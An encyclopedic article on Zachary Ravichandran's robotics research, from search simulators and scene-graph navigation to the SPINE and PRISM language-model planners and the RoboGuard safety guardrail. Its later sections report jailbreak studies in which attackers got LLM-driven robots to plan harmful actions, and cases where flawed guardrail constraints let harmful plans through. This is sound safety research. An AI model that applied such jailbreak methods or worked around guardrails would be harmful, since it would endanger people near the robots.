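# Zachary Ravichandran and the Safety of Robots Controlled by Language Models

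## Education, collaborators and early robotics research

Zachary Ravichandran is a robotics researcher at the University of Pennsylvania. He builds robots that accept missions in ordinary language and carry them out without a full map of the area, and he designs safeguards to stop them from doing harm. The robots rely on foundation models, which developers train on broad data and adapt to many tasks. In most of his systems, the foundation model is a large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind ChatGPT. The LLM writes the robot's high-level plan, and ordinary control software carries it out. Such a robot can act on requests that no engineer foresaw, but a model's mistake or a malicious user's trick can also cause it to move.

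On his website, Ravichandran divides his research into three directions: plans that the robot checks and revises as it perceives more of its surroundings, compact models that run on the robot's own computer, and contextual safety. Contextual safety takes the situation into account, because the same action can be safe in one place and dangerous in another. The planner SPINE and the training method PRISM belong to the first two directions, and the guardrail RoboGuard and the framework CORE belong to the third. SPINE and RoboGuard both depend on the principle that a robot's map should record what things are as well as where they are, an idea he was already using before he came to Penn.

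### Career, advisers and funding

Ravichandran studied electrical engineering, with a minor in computer science, at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute. He then worked for five years at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a Department of Defense research center that builds prototypes for national security needs (MIT Lincoln Laboratory, *R&D 100 Awards*, 2022). Contosta, in *Designing applications to help humanity in ways both large and small*, traces part of his motivation to that job, where he worked with pilots who struggled to find people lost in disasters because of the terrain. He told her that he wanted robots with different abilities to search together, check survivors' vital signs and relay them to first responders.

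At Penn he joined the GRASP Lab (General Robotics, Automation, Sensing and Perception), where he was a doctoral student as of April 29, 2026, according to the lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026). He has a Graduate Research Fellowship from the US National Science Foundation (NSF), and Vijay Kumar and George J. Pappas co-advise his doctorate. Kumar is a roboticist in the mechanical engineering department and the dean of Penn Engineering. Penn CIS, the university's computer science department, lists Pappas's fields as control systems, robotics and formal methods. Formal methods are mathematical techniques for proving that a system obeys a specification. RoboGuard and CORE both draw a good deal on Pappas's areas of expertise.

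Hamed Hassani and Alexander Robey also joined the safety work. Hassani is an associate professor of electrical and systems engineering at Penn whose publications range from optimization and coding theory to machine learning. Robey wrote his doctorate under Hassani and Pappas, finished it in August 2024 and moved to a postdoctoral post at Carnegie Mellon University, according to his CV. He specializes in jailbreaking, which means getting a model to comply with requests that its safety training should make it refuse. He helped develop PAIR, a program that automatically writes, tests and refines jailbreak prompts. He also developed SmoothLLM, a defense that uses random noise to disrupt such attacks. Robey told Magubane, in *AI can write a wedding toast or summarize a paper*, that SmoothLLM needs only a few cheap queries to the model, because an elaborate defense would use too much money, computation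 and energy. A 2024 study of jailbreaking robots, which preceded RoboGuard, combined Ravichandran's knowledge of robots with Robey's knowledge of attacks.

Much of the funding comes from defense agencies. In *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues (2026) acknowledge the NSF fellowship, a grant from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) under its SAFRON program, support from the Army Research Laboratory through a research alliance on teams of intelligent systems, and support from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. US defense money also supported all three early papers described below.

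### The layers of a robot

A mobile robot's software usually has four layers. The first, perception, turns sensor data into estimates. A typical system estimates the robot's own motion from camera and inertial readings, uses a pair of cameras to estimate the distance to surfaces, and runs a neural network that labels each pixel as, for example, floor, wall or chair. The map accumulates those estimates as the robot moves. The planner uses the map to choose a sequence of actions to carry out the mission, such as driving to a doorway and then inspecting a desk. The controller turns each action into motor commands, many times a second, and steers around obstacles. Errors in one layer affect the layers after it, so if perception labels a storage room as an office, even a faultless planner will send the robot to search the wrong room.

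The simplest maps are grids whose cells are either free or occupied. A grid is enough for steering around a wall, but it doesn't represent places such as "the office at the end of the hall". A semantic graph represents them as a network of regions and objects, with links showing which regions connect and which objects the robot can reach or see from them. A graph of a campus might include a parking lot linked to a road, because the robot can drive between them, and a car linked to the parking lot. Software can search the graph for a route. Because the nodes have names, it can also write the graph out as text for a language model to use.

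When an LLM serves as the planner, it receives the user's request, a description of the map and a list of the actions that the robot can perform, and it returns a sequence of those actions. The robot still needs its other software layers. As Pappas told WIRED in November 2025, today's AI models need other programs for sensing and navigation before they can act physically. Designers also keep the LLM out of motor control, partly because it takes far longer to produce a plan than a controller can wait between commands. In *HEROIC* (2026), a simulation study of air and ground robots that coordinate only in natural language, this separation allows a fairly small model, of four to eight billion parameters, to work as a mission planner.

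The gain in flexibility makes safety harder to ensure, because the designer can no longer list the robot's behaviors in advance. Robey told GRASP Lab that robots used to work in settings so predictable that shutting down at preset limits was often enough. In the same article, Pappas gives the example of hot water, which a robot may pour into a mug but not onto someone's hand. A controller that checks only whether the robot will collide with its surroundings would allow both. *Beyond alignment* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls for safeguards at several layers that take the robot's context into account. Ravichandran came to that position from robotics, and his first papers do not involve language models.

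### A simulator for robots that search

Ravichandran's earliest listed work, *Bridging Scene Understanding and Task Execution with Flexible Simulation Environments* (Ravichandran, Griffith and colleagues, 2020), presented a simulator called TESSE. At the time, researchers tested mapping software largely on fixed recordings, partly labeled by hand. Recordings cannot show what a robot would see if it took a different path, and hand labels contain mistakes. TESSE, which runs on the Unity game engine, generates camera images, depth and inertial readings as the simulated robot moves, and provides the exact shape and label of every object in the scene. A researcher can therefore replace one of the robot's estimates with the true value and measure how much of the total error came from that estimate. Antoni Rosinol, Luca Carlone and others at MIT did this while developing a mapping system. They then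 used TESSE to build the first software that automatically produces a 3D scene graph, a layered kind of semantic graph, from sensor data.

TESSE also hosted GOSEEK, a contest at the 2020 International Conference on Robotics and Automation (ICRA). Each entry controlled a robot that had 400 steps to find targets in an unfamiliar office floor. The targets lay only in offices, so a good searcher had to tell an office from a bathroom or a storage room. The score was

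s = r + 0.1p − 0.1(c/l) − 0.1(a/l),

where r is the share of targets found, p the share of collection attempts that succeeded, c the number of collisions, a the number of actions and l the length of the episode. One track supplied perfect sensor data. The other supplied realistic estimates of depth, labels and position, and moved the robot with an imperfect controller.

The organizers' own entry used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a reward. With perfect data, it found 43.4% of the targets and had 76.4 collisions per episode. With realistic, noisy data, it found 30.5% and had 200.5 collisions. A human player with perfect data found 88.9% and had 11.7 collisions. The program could still recognize nearby targets with noisy data, since the precision of its attempts fell only from 21.3% to 18.7%, but it explored much less of the building and got stuck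 in tight spaces. Even with perfect data, it kept returning to rooms it had already visited, which Ravichandran and colleagues took as a sign that it had no robust memory.

The scoring rule also penalized collisions very lightly. Both runs used all 400 steps, so about 124 extra collisions per episode accounted for only about 0.03 points of the fall in the robot's score from 0.34 to 0.17. A robot could do well in this contest while constantly hitting furniture. That is tolerable in a simulator, but it shows that a small scoring penalty gives much less protection than a rule the robot may not break.

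### Navigating over a scene graph

In *Hierarchical Representations and Explicit Memory*, Ravichandran, Peng and colleagues (2021) trained a robot to navigate directly from a 3D scene graph, a map that stored what the robot would otherwise forget during a search. The paper appeared at ICRA in 2022, with Carlone as senior author. The graph has five layers. The lowest is a detailed 3D surface, followed by objects and moving agents, then "places", then rooms, and finally buildings. Places are points of free space, linked wherever the robot can travel between them in a straight line.

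The method works in three stages:

1. The software takes the part of the graph that the robot has observed so far, drops the surface layer, which can have millions of points, and recomputes every position relative to the robot. Each node carries ten numbers, covering its position, size, type, label and distance to obstacles, and whether the robot has already been within two meters of it.
2. It adds eight "action" nodes in a circle one meter around the robot. An action node gets a link to a nearby graph node only if the straight line between them is free of obstacles. These links tie the map to the robot's immediate surroundings.
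3. A graph neural network, a neural network that computes over nodes and links, runs three rounds of message passing. In each round every node updates its numbers using its neighbors' numbers, so after three rounds an action node holds information from up to three links away. The network then turns the action nodes' numbers into probabilities for moving forward, turning left and turning right.

The researchers trained the network for a million steps in simulated office environments and tested it in three others. In each episode, the robot had 400 steps to collect 30 invisible targets, which lay only in offices and conference rooms. The researchers compared the network with programs that used images or a local map of distances to obstacles, and with reduced versions of their own method. The table gives averages per episode.

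| Version | Targets found | Collisions | Area explored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full scene graph | 44.2% | 90.0 | 59.1 m² |
| Scene graph without rooms and objects | 41.9% | 91.9 | 58.3 m² |
| Scene graph without memory | 38.6% | 67.2 | 53.0 m² |
| Color, depth and label images | 39.7% | 45.3 | 53.3 m² |
| Color images only | 38.4% | 82.4 | 50.0 m² |
| Local obstacle-distance map | 31.6% | 197.5 | 38.6 m² |

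The robot found the most targets with the full graph. Most of the benefit in this task came from memory, one of the two ideas in the paper's title, which recorded where the robot had been. Removing it lowered the share of targets found by 5.6 percentage points. Removing the room and object layers, which showed what kind of room the robot was in, lowered it by 2.3 points, and the 95% confidence intervals with and without those layers overlap slightly. The graph also represented nearby obstacles poorly, and the robot using it collided twice as often as the one that used color, depth and label images.

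All of these robots had perfect perception, and their scene graphs came from the simulator's own data. To estimate what would happen on a real machine, Ravichandran and colleagues corrupted the labels at random. Once roughly 40% of them were wrong, the robot found fewer targets than the version with no room or object labels. Bad labels can be worse than none because the robot acts on them. In the 2022 MIT thesis *Towards Self-Supervised Object Representations and 3D Scene Graph Based Navigation*, Peng reported that existing methods for building scene graphs produced sparse and sometimes spurious objects with incorrect labels, partly because the labeling networks can perform poorly outside their training conditions. The same weakness matters for any later system whose planner or guardrail relies on a semantic graph.

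### Teams without a reliable network

At Penn, Ravichandran's research moved from simulated offices to fields, forests and city blocks. A team of robots can cover more ground there than a single robot, but it soon spreads beyond radio range. Cladera, Ravichandran and colleagues (2023) built a system called MOCHA for this situation, described it in *Enabling Large-scale Heterogeneous Collaboration with Opportunistic Communications*, and presented it at ICRA in 2024. Many earlier systems tried to keep all robots connected or made them return to agreed meeting points. MOCHA lets robots move out of range and exchange data whenever any two come within range of each other.

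Each robot keeps a database of the latest messages from every member of the team. When two robots meet, one requests a list of six-byte headers from the other, each identifying the robot that produced a message, the topic and the time. The first robot compares the list with its own and requests only the newer messages, in order of priority. It compares timestamps only between messages from the same source, so the robots' clocks need not agree. Since every robot also stores and forwards the others' data, a drone can carry a map between two ground robots that were never in contact with each other.

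In the trials, the drone built a semantic map from above and passed it to ground robots, which used it to locate themselves, find objects such as cars and plan routes to them. The drone followed fixed rules. It explored for three minutes, then looked for each ground robot in turn, hovered over any it found until the exchange was complete, and returned to exploring. The tests ran for 116 minutes in total across three sites, and the ground robots covered 17.8 km. All but seven of the 1,720 exchanges finished, but the robots began an exchange only when the signal was already strong, as Cladera and colleagues acknowledge. The completion rate also doesn't measure how long a robot might wait for its next exchange.

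Simulations tested larger teams, under the pessimistic assumption that only one robot could transmit at a time. With a 30-meter radio range, one drone and ten ground robots found 93.3% of the goals. Adding a second drone congested the channel, which raised the average wait for a message from 3.2 to 6.8 seconds and reduced the share of goals found to 73.3%. But with only three ground robots at the same range, a second drone raised the share from 40% to 60%.

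The trials also matter for robots that depend on a language model, because a planner running on a remote server is useless while the robot is out of contact. The MOCHA team did not face this problem, since each robot carried its own software and the engineers had chosen the targets and written the drone's rules before takeoff. A different mission would have needed new rules. Ravichandran wanted robots that could reason more freely about their surroundings, starting with whether they were in a forest or on a street, and he told Contosta that large language models were "a promising way to provide such commonsense reasoning abilities."

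## Planning field missions with language models

A user who tells a robot "Communications are down. Why?" gives it a goal without instructions. The robot must infer that radio towers matter, find a way to them, inspect them and report the damage, often with an outdated map. In *SPINE*, Ravichandran, Murali and colleagues (2024) call such a mission incomplete because it implies tasks and objects that the user doesn't name. Earlier LLM planners typically relied on a user to spell out the tasks or on a complete map, but SPINE, which appeared at ICRA in 2025, requires neither.

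### How SPINE turns a request into actions

SPINE starts with the user's request and a partial semantic graph, which may come from satellite images, a drone or an earlier mission. The LLM receives the graph as text, with coordinates for every region and object.

A standing prompt gives the LLM five worked examples and a small library of actions. The robot can drive to a region, look for objects there, explore the area around it or extend the map toward a coordinate. It can also inspect an object by sending a picture and a question to a vision-language model (VLM), which answers in text. The LLM can also set the kinds of objects that the detector looks for, ask the user for clarification, or end the mission with an answer.

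Planning then runs in a loop:

1. The LLM writes out the goal, the relevant parts of the map, its reasoning and a sequence of actions.
2. A validator checks the sequence. If it finds a fault, it returns a message that names the fault, and the LLM tries again. After a set number of failed attempts, SPINE asks the user for a new task.
3. The robot begins to carry out the approved plan.
4. The mapping software adds or removes regions, objects and links as the robot moves. It sends the changes to the LLM as text, and the LLM revises the rest of the plan.

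The validator is ordinary code, so it can't hallucinate as a second language model could. It applies three checks. The syntax check requires a real action with the right kind of arguments. The reachability check requires the current map to contain a path to any region the robot is supposed to visit. The explorability check covers trips beyond the mapped area, where no path exists yet. The code searches step by step for a clear route toward the goal. If an obstacle blocks it, the robot goes to the closest point it can reach and the LLM receives the reason.

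The LLM computes a′ = π_g(S, M, h, f), where S is the mission, M the map, h the history of actions, f the validator's feedback and a′ the proposed actions. The validator computes (a, f) = π_v(a′, M), where a denotes the approved actions. Because the validator doesn't receive S, it can check whether the robot is able to carry out the proposed actions, but not whether they would serve the user.

The SPINE paper illustrates the loop with a user who needs to cross a river. The map contains the robot's starting region at (0, 0), a dock at (0, 1) and a link between them, but not the boat at (0, 2). The LLM infers that a boat would help and that boats are often near docks, so it sets the detector to look for boats and proposes mapping the dock. The proposal passes because the action is valid and the map contains a path to the dock. A plan to drive straight to the boat would have failed because the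 boat wasn't on the map. At the dock, the detector finds the boat, the software adds it to the graph with a link to the dock, and the LLM ends the mission by reporting the boat's location to the user.

### Tests against planners with more information

Ravichandran and colleagues compared SPINE with two alternatives. One was an LLM planner that needed a full map, so the robot had to survey the whole area before planning. The other received step-by-step instructions from a user. The simulated site covered more than 40,000 m², and the real one, an office park, more than 20,000 m². A Clearpath Jackal, a small wheeled robot, carried out the real missions. The table gives averages per mission.

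| Setting and planner | Success | Time | Distance | User messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation: SPINE | 94.3% | 537 s | 312 m | 1 |
| Simulation: full map first | 100% | 1,245 s | 677 m | 1 |
| Simulation: step-by-step instructions | 100% | 523 s | 292 m | 4 |
| Real robot: SPINE | 100% | 1,126 s | 224 m | 1 |
| Real robot: full map first | 100% | 3,701 s | 571 m | 1 |
| Real robot: step-by-step instructions | 100% | 1,035 s | 202 m | 5 |

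SPINE was nearly as fast as a robot directed by an expert, and it needed only the original request. Its advantage over the full-map planner comes from skipping the survey. This advantage matters most after a storm or in an unfamiliar place, and less at a site where many missions can share one map.

All of SPINE's failures in simulation came from the mission about broken communications. In some runs, the robot inspected one tower, found damage and ended the mission without checking the other. Every action in those runs was feasible, so the validator rejected none of them.

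The success rates come from five missions, each run one to three times, and only two of the missions took place on the real robot. With so few runs, no count of complete successes gives 94.3%, so the figure probably involves averaging or partial credit. A person also had to take over once during SPINE's tests when the robot tried to drive through an obstacle, because its lidar, a laser scanner that measures distance, didn't register obstacles closer than about a meter.

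Another experiment compared the system with and without the validator. The researchers gave both versions the same mission, deleted random parts of the starting map and averaged the results over four trials. The validator helped more when the map was less complete, because the LLM tended to invent links between regions and places to explore. This supports the design, though four trials of one mission can't give a precise estimate of the benefit.

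### Longer missions and a drone's map

In *Air-Ground Collaboration for Language-Specified Missions in Unknown Environments*, Cladera, Ravichandran and colleagues (2025) used SPINE at larger sites and added a drone to supply the map. When a user reports a chemical spill, the ground robot's LLM picks relevant objects, such as barrels and people, and sends the list to the drone. The drone detects those objects and the roads in its images, builds a semantic graph and sends it back through MOCHA, the team's earlier communication system. After a kilometer of flight, the graph took up 12 to 17 kilobytes, compared with 530 to 699 kilobytes for an earlier system's image-based maps.

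In a test where the ground robot had to find a spill about 100 meters away, it failed all three attempts without a map but succeeded in five of six with the drone's map. With a full map drawn from satellite images, it succeeded in all three attempts and drove about as far (101 meters, against 105 with the drone's map). The LLM was good at choosing what to look for but poor at exploring unknown ground over long distances, so it depended on a map from another source.

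That dependence also limits the validator. Cladera and colleagues checked the drone's road links by hand and found that about one in ten was wrong, with some running through buildings. A false link passes the reachability check, which uses only the map. SPINE detects the error when the controller can't find a way through. It then deletes the link and plans again, which happened 8 times in one long demonstration and 15 times in another. Curbs, puddles and potholes were harder to handle because the ground robot's sensors often missed them too. A safety operator had to step in, and the robot drove itself 90% and 93% of the time in the two demonstrations.

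Ravichandran, Cladera and colleagues (2025), in *Deploying Foundation Model-Enabled Air and Ground Robots in the Field*, counted 12 of 14 ground robot missions as successes, including two that needed a brief manual takeover. Both failures occurred on a 1.2-kilometer mission, the longest of the set. In one, leaves blowing around the lidar ruined the robot's estimate of its position. In the other, the robot lost its radio link and could not reach GPT-4o, the OpenAI model that wrote its plans. To maintain that link, the researchers had set up relay radios around the site and brought in internet access by cellular or satellite. A disaster area may have neither, and responders may not have time to set up relays.

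### PRISM: a planner that fits on the robot

The alternative is to run the language model on the robot's own computer, which can run only a small model. Small models plan badly by default, so Ravichandran and colleagues used distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one. In a preliminary trial, they trained Llama 3.2 3B, a Meta model with three billion parameters, on plans from GPT-4o. Its success rate on eleven short planning problems rose from 9.2% to 72.7%. They then put the model on a drone, in what they believe was the first demonstration of a drone planning from language with all computation on board. The drone completed three of four missions and went to the wrong parking lot in the other. The model still had trouble revising a plan when the map changed, because its training data contained no long missions.

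PRISM, which Ravichandran, Hounie and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling On-device Language Models for Robot Planning with Minimal Human Intervention*, presented at the Conference on Robot Learning, generates those missions automatically:

1. GPT-4o invents an environment, written as a text graph, and a set of tasks to go with it. One example is a seaside boardwalk, with a task asking whether a lamppost lights any of the benches.
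2. Software hides a random part of the graph, so the planner starts with a partial map, as it would in the field.
3. GPT-4o, acting as the planner, works on the task. After each action, software looks up what a robot would have observed and reveals it. On the boardwalk, the planner maps its starting area, discovers a path to the next stretch, moves there, explores, and finds the benches linked to the same region as the lamppost.
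4. PRISM discards any run that hits the limit on planning steps.
5. The small model trains on the remaining runs.

Training adjusts the small model π to minimize the average over all runs of

−Σ_t log π(a_t | task, observations and actions so far),

where a_t is the action that GPT-4o chose at step t. The sum is small when the small model assigns a high probability to each of GPT-4o's choices. Nobody has to label data or build a physical simulation. The user supplies only the existing planner and a description of its inputs and actions, and the finished model takes up less than five gigabytes of memory.

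Ravichandran and colleagues applied PRISM to SPINE and to two planners from other groups, SayCan and LLM-Planner. SayCan directs a robot arm, here in a simulated task with colored blocks and bowls. LLM-Planner handles simulated household chores, such as heating an apple and putting it in the trash. The table shows how often each planner succeeded with each model.

| Planner | Llama 3.2 3B | After PRISM | GPT-4o | PRISM as a share of GPT-4o |
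|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPINE | 13.5% | 92.0% | 98.1% | 94% |
| SayCan | 10.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 100% |
| LLM-Planner | 1.8% | 15.5% | 16.5% | 94% |

According to the paper's summary, PRISM raises the small model to "over 93%" of GPT-4o's performance. This figure is the share in the last column, not a success rate. On household chores, the distilled model came close to GPT-4o, but both failed more than four times out of five. Distillation can bring a small model up to the level of its teacher, but the small model will also do poorly if its teacher does.

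In the SPINE tasks, the distilled model and GPT-4o both succeeded every time when the user named the target and the robot only had to map known regions. When the robot had to infer the target and also explore unknown space, the distilled model succeeded in 75% of tasks, GPT-4o in 83.3%, and the undistilled model in none.

Running on board also made response times steadier. Over a wired connection, GPT-4o took 3.64 seconds on average, and the distilled model's time was within 0.2 seconds of that. When the researchers added 200 milliseconds of network delay to imitate a satellite link and relay radios, GPT-4o's average rose to 4.90 seconds. The distilled model was unaffected, and it would have kept working without a connection.

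On a sample of eleven tasks, the full method succeeded in 90.9%. When the training data was generated without hiding part of the map, the rate fell to 63.6%, because the model had not been trained to act on new observations. When the data included runs that timed out, the rate fell to 45.5%, and the model copied GPT-4o's tendency to repeat actions that had already failed. The filter removes only unfinished runs, so if GPT-4o ends a mission early with a wrong answer, as it might after inspecting one of two towers, that run stays in the training data.

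These results also come from older models. The original SPINE used GPT-4, from 2023, while GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 both date from 2024. Stronger models have replaced them all, so the absolute scores are a poor guide to what a planner could achieve in late 2026. The comparisons between versions of the same system are more informative. Other researchers also use distillation for robots. *Ro-SLM*, by Wang, Li and colleagues, distills large models into small ones for robot planning and code, and *LocalNav*, by Baumann, Boyle and colleagues (2026), distills VLMs for robots that search for objects.

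### Dividing a mission among different robots

*Heterogeneous Robot Collaboration in Unstructured Environments with Grounded Generative Intelligence* (Ravichandran, Cladera and colleagues, 2025) extends SPINE to teams of robots with different strengths. In the resulting system, SPINE-HT, a user describes the mission and the team in ordinary language, for example that one robot is fast, another can cross rough ground and a third carries a strong radio. GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, breaks the mission into tasks and marks which ones must wait for others. A validator like SPINE's checks that each task is feasible. The LLM and the software that assigns tasks to robots run at a base station, so only the base station needs the internet, and robots can drop out of contact during the mission.

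A conventional optimization method, not the LLM, then decides which robot does what. Let X_rt be 1 if robot r gets task t and 0 otherwise, and let C_rt be the distance that the robot would have to travel, or a prohibitively large number if it can't do the task. The software chooses the assignment that minimizes

Σ_r Σ_t C_rt X_rt,

with exactly one task for each robot and at most one robot for each task. A robot with nothing useful to do gets an "idle" task. When Ravichandran and colleagues let the LLM assign the robots directly, the team still completed all six test missions, but the share of tasks that went to the right robot fell from 90.2% to 80.0%, because the LLM ignored distances. When they instead cut off the updates from the robots, no mission succeeded.

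In 24 simulated missions, SPINE-HT succeeded in 100% of those testing task generation, 75% of those testing reasoning about robots' abilities, and 100% of those testing exploration. COHERENT, an earlier LLM planner for mixed robot teams, succeeded in 37.5%, 37.5% and 50%, respectively. SPINE-HT also completed 14 of 16 real missions with two to four robots, and needed about 15% more tasks than an expert's plan. In one of these missions, a drone mapped distant roads, a Jackal relayed radio signals, a larger wheeled robot covered rough terrain, and a four-legged Spot found and inspected a chemical barrel.

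There were two kinds of failure. In one example, the LLM kept proposing a destination that the robot couldn't reach, and the validator blocked it each time until the mission ran out of attempts. In another, a robot reported that it had failed a task, but the LLM misread the message and declared the mission a success. The validator stopped every physically impossible task in these experiments, but Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that checking whether tasks match the mission's goals remains an open problem.

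### Plans that are feasible but harmful

The SPINE paper describes its validator as a safety check, but it uses "safety" to mean that the robot has a clear path and a valid command. None of the three checks covers the effects on people nearby. For instance, several SPINE-HT missions involve a robot blocking a road to oncoming traffic after a chemical spill. The validator confirms that the robot can reach the road, but it would approve the same action on an ordinary day, when a robot parked in the road would only endanger drivers.

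Moving the model onto the robot doesn't close this gap. PRISM trains the small model to reproduce the large model's choices, and a harmful plan that finishes within the step limit would pass PRISM's filter. Ravichandran and colleagues cite evidence that even the most capable LLMs can produce harmful robot actions, and they expect distilled planners to inherit the weakness. They propose building safety objectives into the distillation or, in the short term, adding a separate safeguard such as RoboGuard, which Ravichandran had helped develop earlier that year.

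## RoboGuard and the turn to robot safety

In October 2024, Ravichandran, Robey, Kumar, Hassani and Pappas showed that attackers could get robots run by language models to take harmful physical actions despite the models' safety training. In 2025, Jones, Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues reported a similar weakness in models that turn images and instructions directly into motion. Penn informed the manufacturers before publishing the 2024 finding, according to its announcement, *Penn Engineering Research Discovers Critical Vulnerabilities in AI-Enabled Robots* (Wojcik, 2024). In it, Kumar said the group was developing a way to verify that robots take only actions that conform to social norms. Five months after the announcement, the five researchers who made the 2024 finding released RoboGuard.

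RoboGuard is a guardrail, a component outside the planner that checks each plan and blocks or replaces an unsafe one. It checks for harm, whereas SPINE's validator checks for feasibility. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) sets four requirements for a guardrail: it should recognize danger in many settings, work with any LLM planner, leave harmless missions alone, and add little computation or delay.

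### How RoboGuard checks a plan

RoboGuard uses an LLM to decide what general safety rules mean in the robot's current surroundings, and conventional software to decide whether a plan obeys them:

1. Before deployment, a designer writes a few general rules and describes the robot's actions. In the main tests, the rules were to respect privacy, not to harm anyone and to avoid hazardous areas.
2. During the mission, a second LLM, separate from the planner, receives the robot's semantic graph as text. It goes through the rules one at a time, reasons about which objects and regions each rule concerns, and writes specific constraints in a formal language.
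3. Software joins the constraints into a single formula, φ_safe = φ₁ ∧ φ₂ ∧ … ∧ φₙ, where ∧ means "and".
4. The software feeds the planner's proposed actions, in order, to an automaton built from φ_safe. An automaton is a simple machine that has a fixed set of states and changes state according to each item it reads.
5. If the automaton finishes in an accepting state, the robot carries out the plan. Otherwise, RoboGuard returns φ_safe in place of the plan.

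Ravichandran and colleagues call the second LLM the "root-of-trust" LLM, after the computer security term for a component that the rest of a system relies on. It never receives the user's request, so a user who jailbreaks the planner has no direct way to make the second LLM disregard its rules.

The drawback of this shield is that the LLM, without the request, can't distinguish a carpenter who needs a hammer from someone who wants a weapon. In one of the paper's examples, the LLM barred the robot from inspecting the knife, the hammer and the drill on its map, and those constraints would have applied to any user.

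### A person and a doorway

The constraints are in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for rules about sequences of events. In RoboGuard, the basic statements of the language are the actions the robot could take on its current map. If the map has two regions and the robot can only drive, there are two statements, goto(region_1) and goto(region_2). Operators combine these statements into rules. G means "always", F means "at some point", X means "at the next step", U means "until", ! means "not" and → means "implies".

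One map in the paper has a person in a region called ground_21 and also contains a doorway. From the rule against harming anyone, the LLM derived these two constraints, among others:

G(!goto(ground_21))

G(goto(doorway_1) → F(!goto(doorway_1)))

The first forbids the robot from ever driving to ground_21, where it could hit the person. The second requires a robot that drives to the doorway to do something else later, so that it doesn't block the way out.

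An automaton for these two constraints needs three states. It starts in a "clear" state and moves to "waiting" when the robot drives to the doorway. Any other permitted action returns it to "clear". If the robot drives to ground_21, the automaton enters a "broken" state that it can't leave. Only "clear" is accepting. The table shows the results it would give for four short plans on a map that also has an empty hallway, hall_1.

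| Plan | States after each action | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| goto(hall_1) | clear | accept |
| goto(doorway_1), goto(hall_1) | waiting, clear | accept |
| goto(doorway_1) | waiting | reject |
| goto(hall_1), goto(ground_21) | clear, broken | reject |

The LLM justified the doorway constraint by saying that the robot must leave immediately, but the formula requires only that it leave at some point, and LTL measures time in steps rather than minutes. The basic statements also describe the robot's commands rather than its position. Read literally, the formula would therefore accept a plan to drive to the doorway and then send the user an answer, even though the robot would still be in the doorway.

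The formula follows a pattern in the LLM's standing instructions, which offer it as a template for any rule about blocking a place. The LLM's contribution was to recognize that a doorway is such a place, a kind of judgment that a fixed list of forbidden regions can't supply.

### What the guarantee covers

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that RoboGuard's second stage always returns a safe result, whatever the planner proposes. But the theorem defines "safe" as satisfying φ_safe, the constraints inferred by an LLM. The researchers acknowledge that safety depends on how well these constraints match the designer's understanding of safety. If the constraints omit a danger, the automaton will approve a plan that poses it.

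Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2026) found such errors when they tested RoboGuard independently in *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots*. They traced every harmful plan that got past RoboGuard to a faulty formula. One request combined a harmless chore with an instruction to leave an oven running with its door open. The LLM produced the constraint G(!switchoff(oven)), which forbids the robot from turning the oven off, and RoboGuard approved the whole plan.

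The paper also describes RoboGuard as producing a plan that "maximally follows" the user's preferences while remaining safe. RoboGuard adapts an earlier method for reconciling conflicting specifications, but the printed algorithm is much coarser than that description suggests, because it returns either the entire proposed plan or φ_safe. If a robot is to inspect five desks and a person is standing next to the last one, the algorithm doesn't keep the first four inspections. φ_safe consists mostly of prohibitions, which a robot can usually satisfy by staying where it is, so the planner has to propose something new to get anything useful done after a rejection.

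Taheri and colleagues measured the consequences with 97 longer requests, most of which mixed legitimate tasks with a harmful one. They counted a success only when the robot refused the harmful part and completed everything else. Their own system, RuleGraph, succeeded in 83.5% of cases, while RoboGuard succeeded in 16.5%. They designed the test around the problem that RuleGraph solves, so a large gap is unsurprising. But a guardrail that followed the user as far as safety allowed would have done well on it.

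### Tests on SPINE

The journal version of the paper, which *IEEE Robotics and Automation Letters* accepted on February 16, 2026, reports more than 1,500 trials with SPINE as the planner. Both SPINE and RoboGuard used GPT-4o as their LLM. The researchers wrote 70 harmful requests, ten wordings for each of seven behaviors, which ranged from entering a restricted area to injuring a person. They tried each request in a small indoor space, a full office floor and an outdoor office park, for 210 trials per type of attack. The trials used maps built by a real robot, with objects and regions randomly added and removed. The researchers also used ten harmless requests to test whether RoboGuard interfered with ordinary work.

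| Requests | Without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests carried out | 100% | 100% |
| Harmful plans: plain request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Harmful plans: simple jailbreak | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| Harmful plans: automated jailbreak | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| Same, attacker sees RoboGuard's decisions | – | 2.5% |
| Same, attacker also sees the map | – | 2.9% |
| Same, attacker also sees the constraints | – | 3.8% |
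| Same, attacker sees all of these | – | 5.2% |

GPT-4o's own safety training stopped nearly all the plain requests but few of the jailbreaks. Against jailbreaks, RoboGuard cut the share of harmful plans that got through from 92.3% to 2.3%, or about 5 in 210. The number rose to about 11 with the best-informed attacker, so knowing RoboGuard's inner workings helps an attacker somewhat.

The harmless requests were a mild test because they only involved finding objects or looking at places, not dealing with people. A constraint such as "never drive to a region with a person in it" would not interfere with these missions, but it would stop a robot from delivering anything to anyone. In a supplementary experiment, the researchers replaced the rules with ones for disaster response, which required the robot to avoid hazards and keep out of first responders' way but did not mention privacy or harm.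 The harmless requests then included checking on injured people, and RoboGuard allowed them. Across this scenario and one set at a construction site, 2.5% of the harmful plans got through with RoboGuard, compared with 97.5% without it. A designer can therefore adapt RoboGuard to a new job by rewriting a few sentences, but has to know in advance which rules would get in the way.

Another experiment, run only on the office floor, tested the value of the LLM's step-by-step reasoning. With reasoning, 4.3% of the harmful plans got through. When the LLM wrote its constraints without reasoning first, 12.8% did, because it missed some constraints and got others wrong. Ravichandran and colleagues also increased the randomness of the LLM's output. This made no difference with reasoning, but without it the failure rate rose to 25.7%. All four versions checked plans against the constraints in the same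 way, so the differences came from the constraints themselves.

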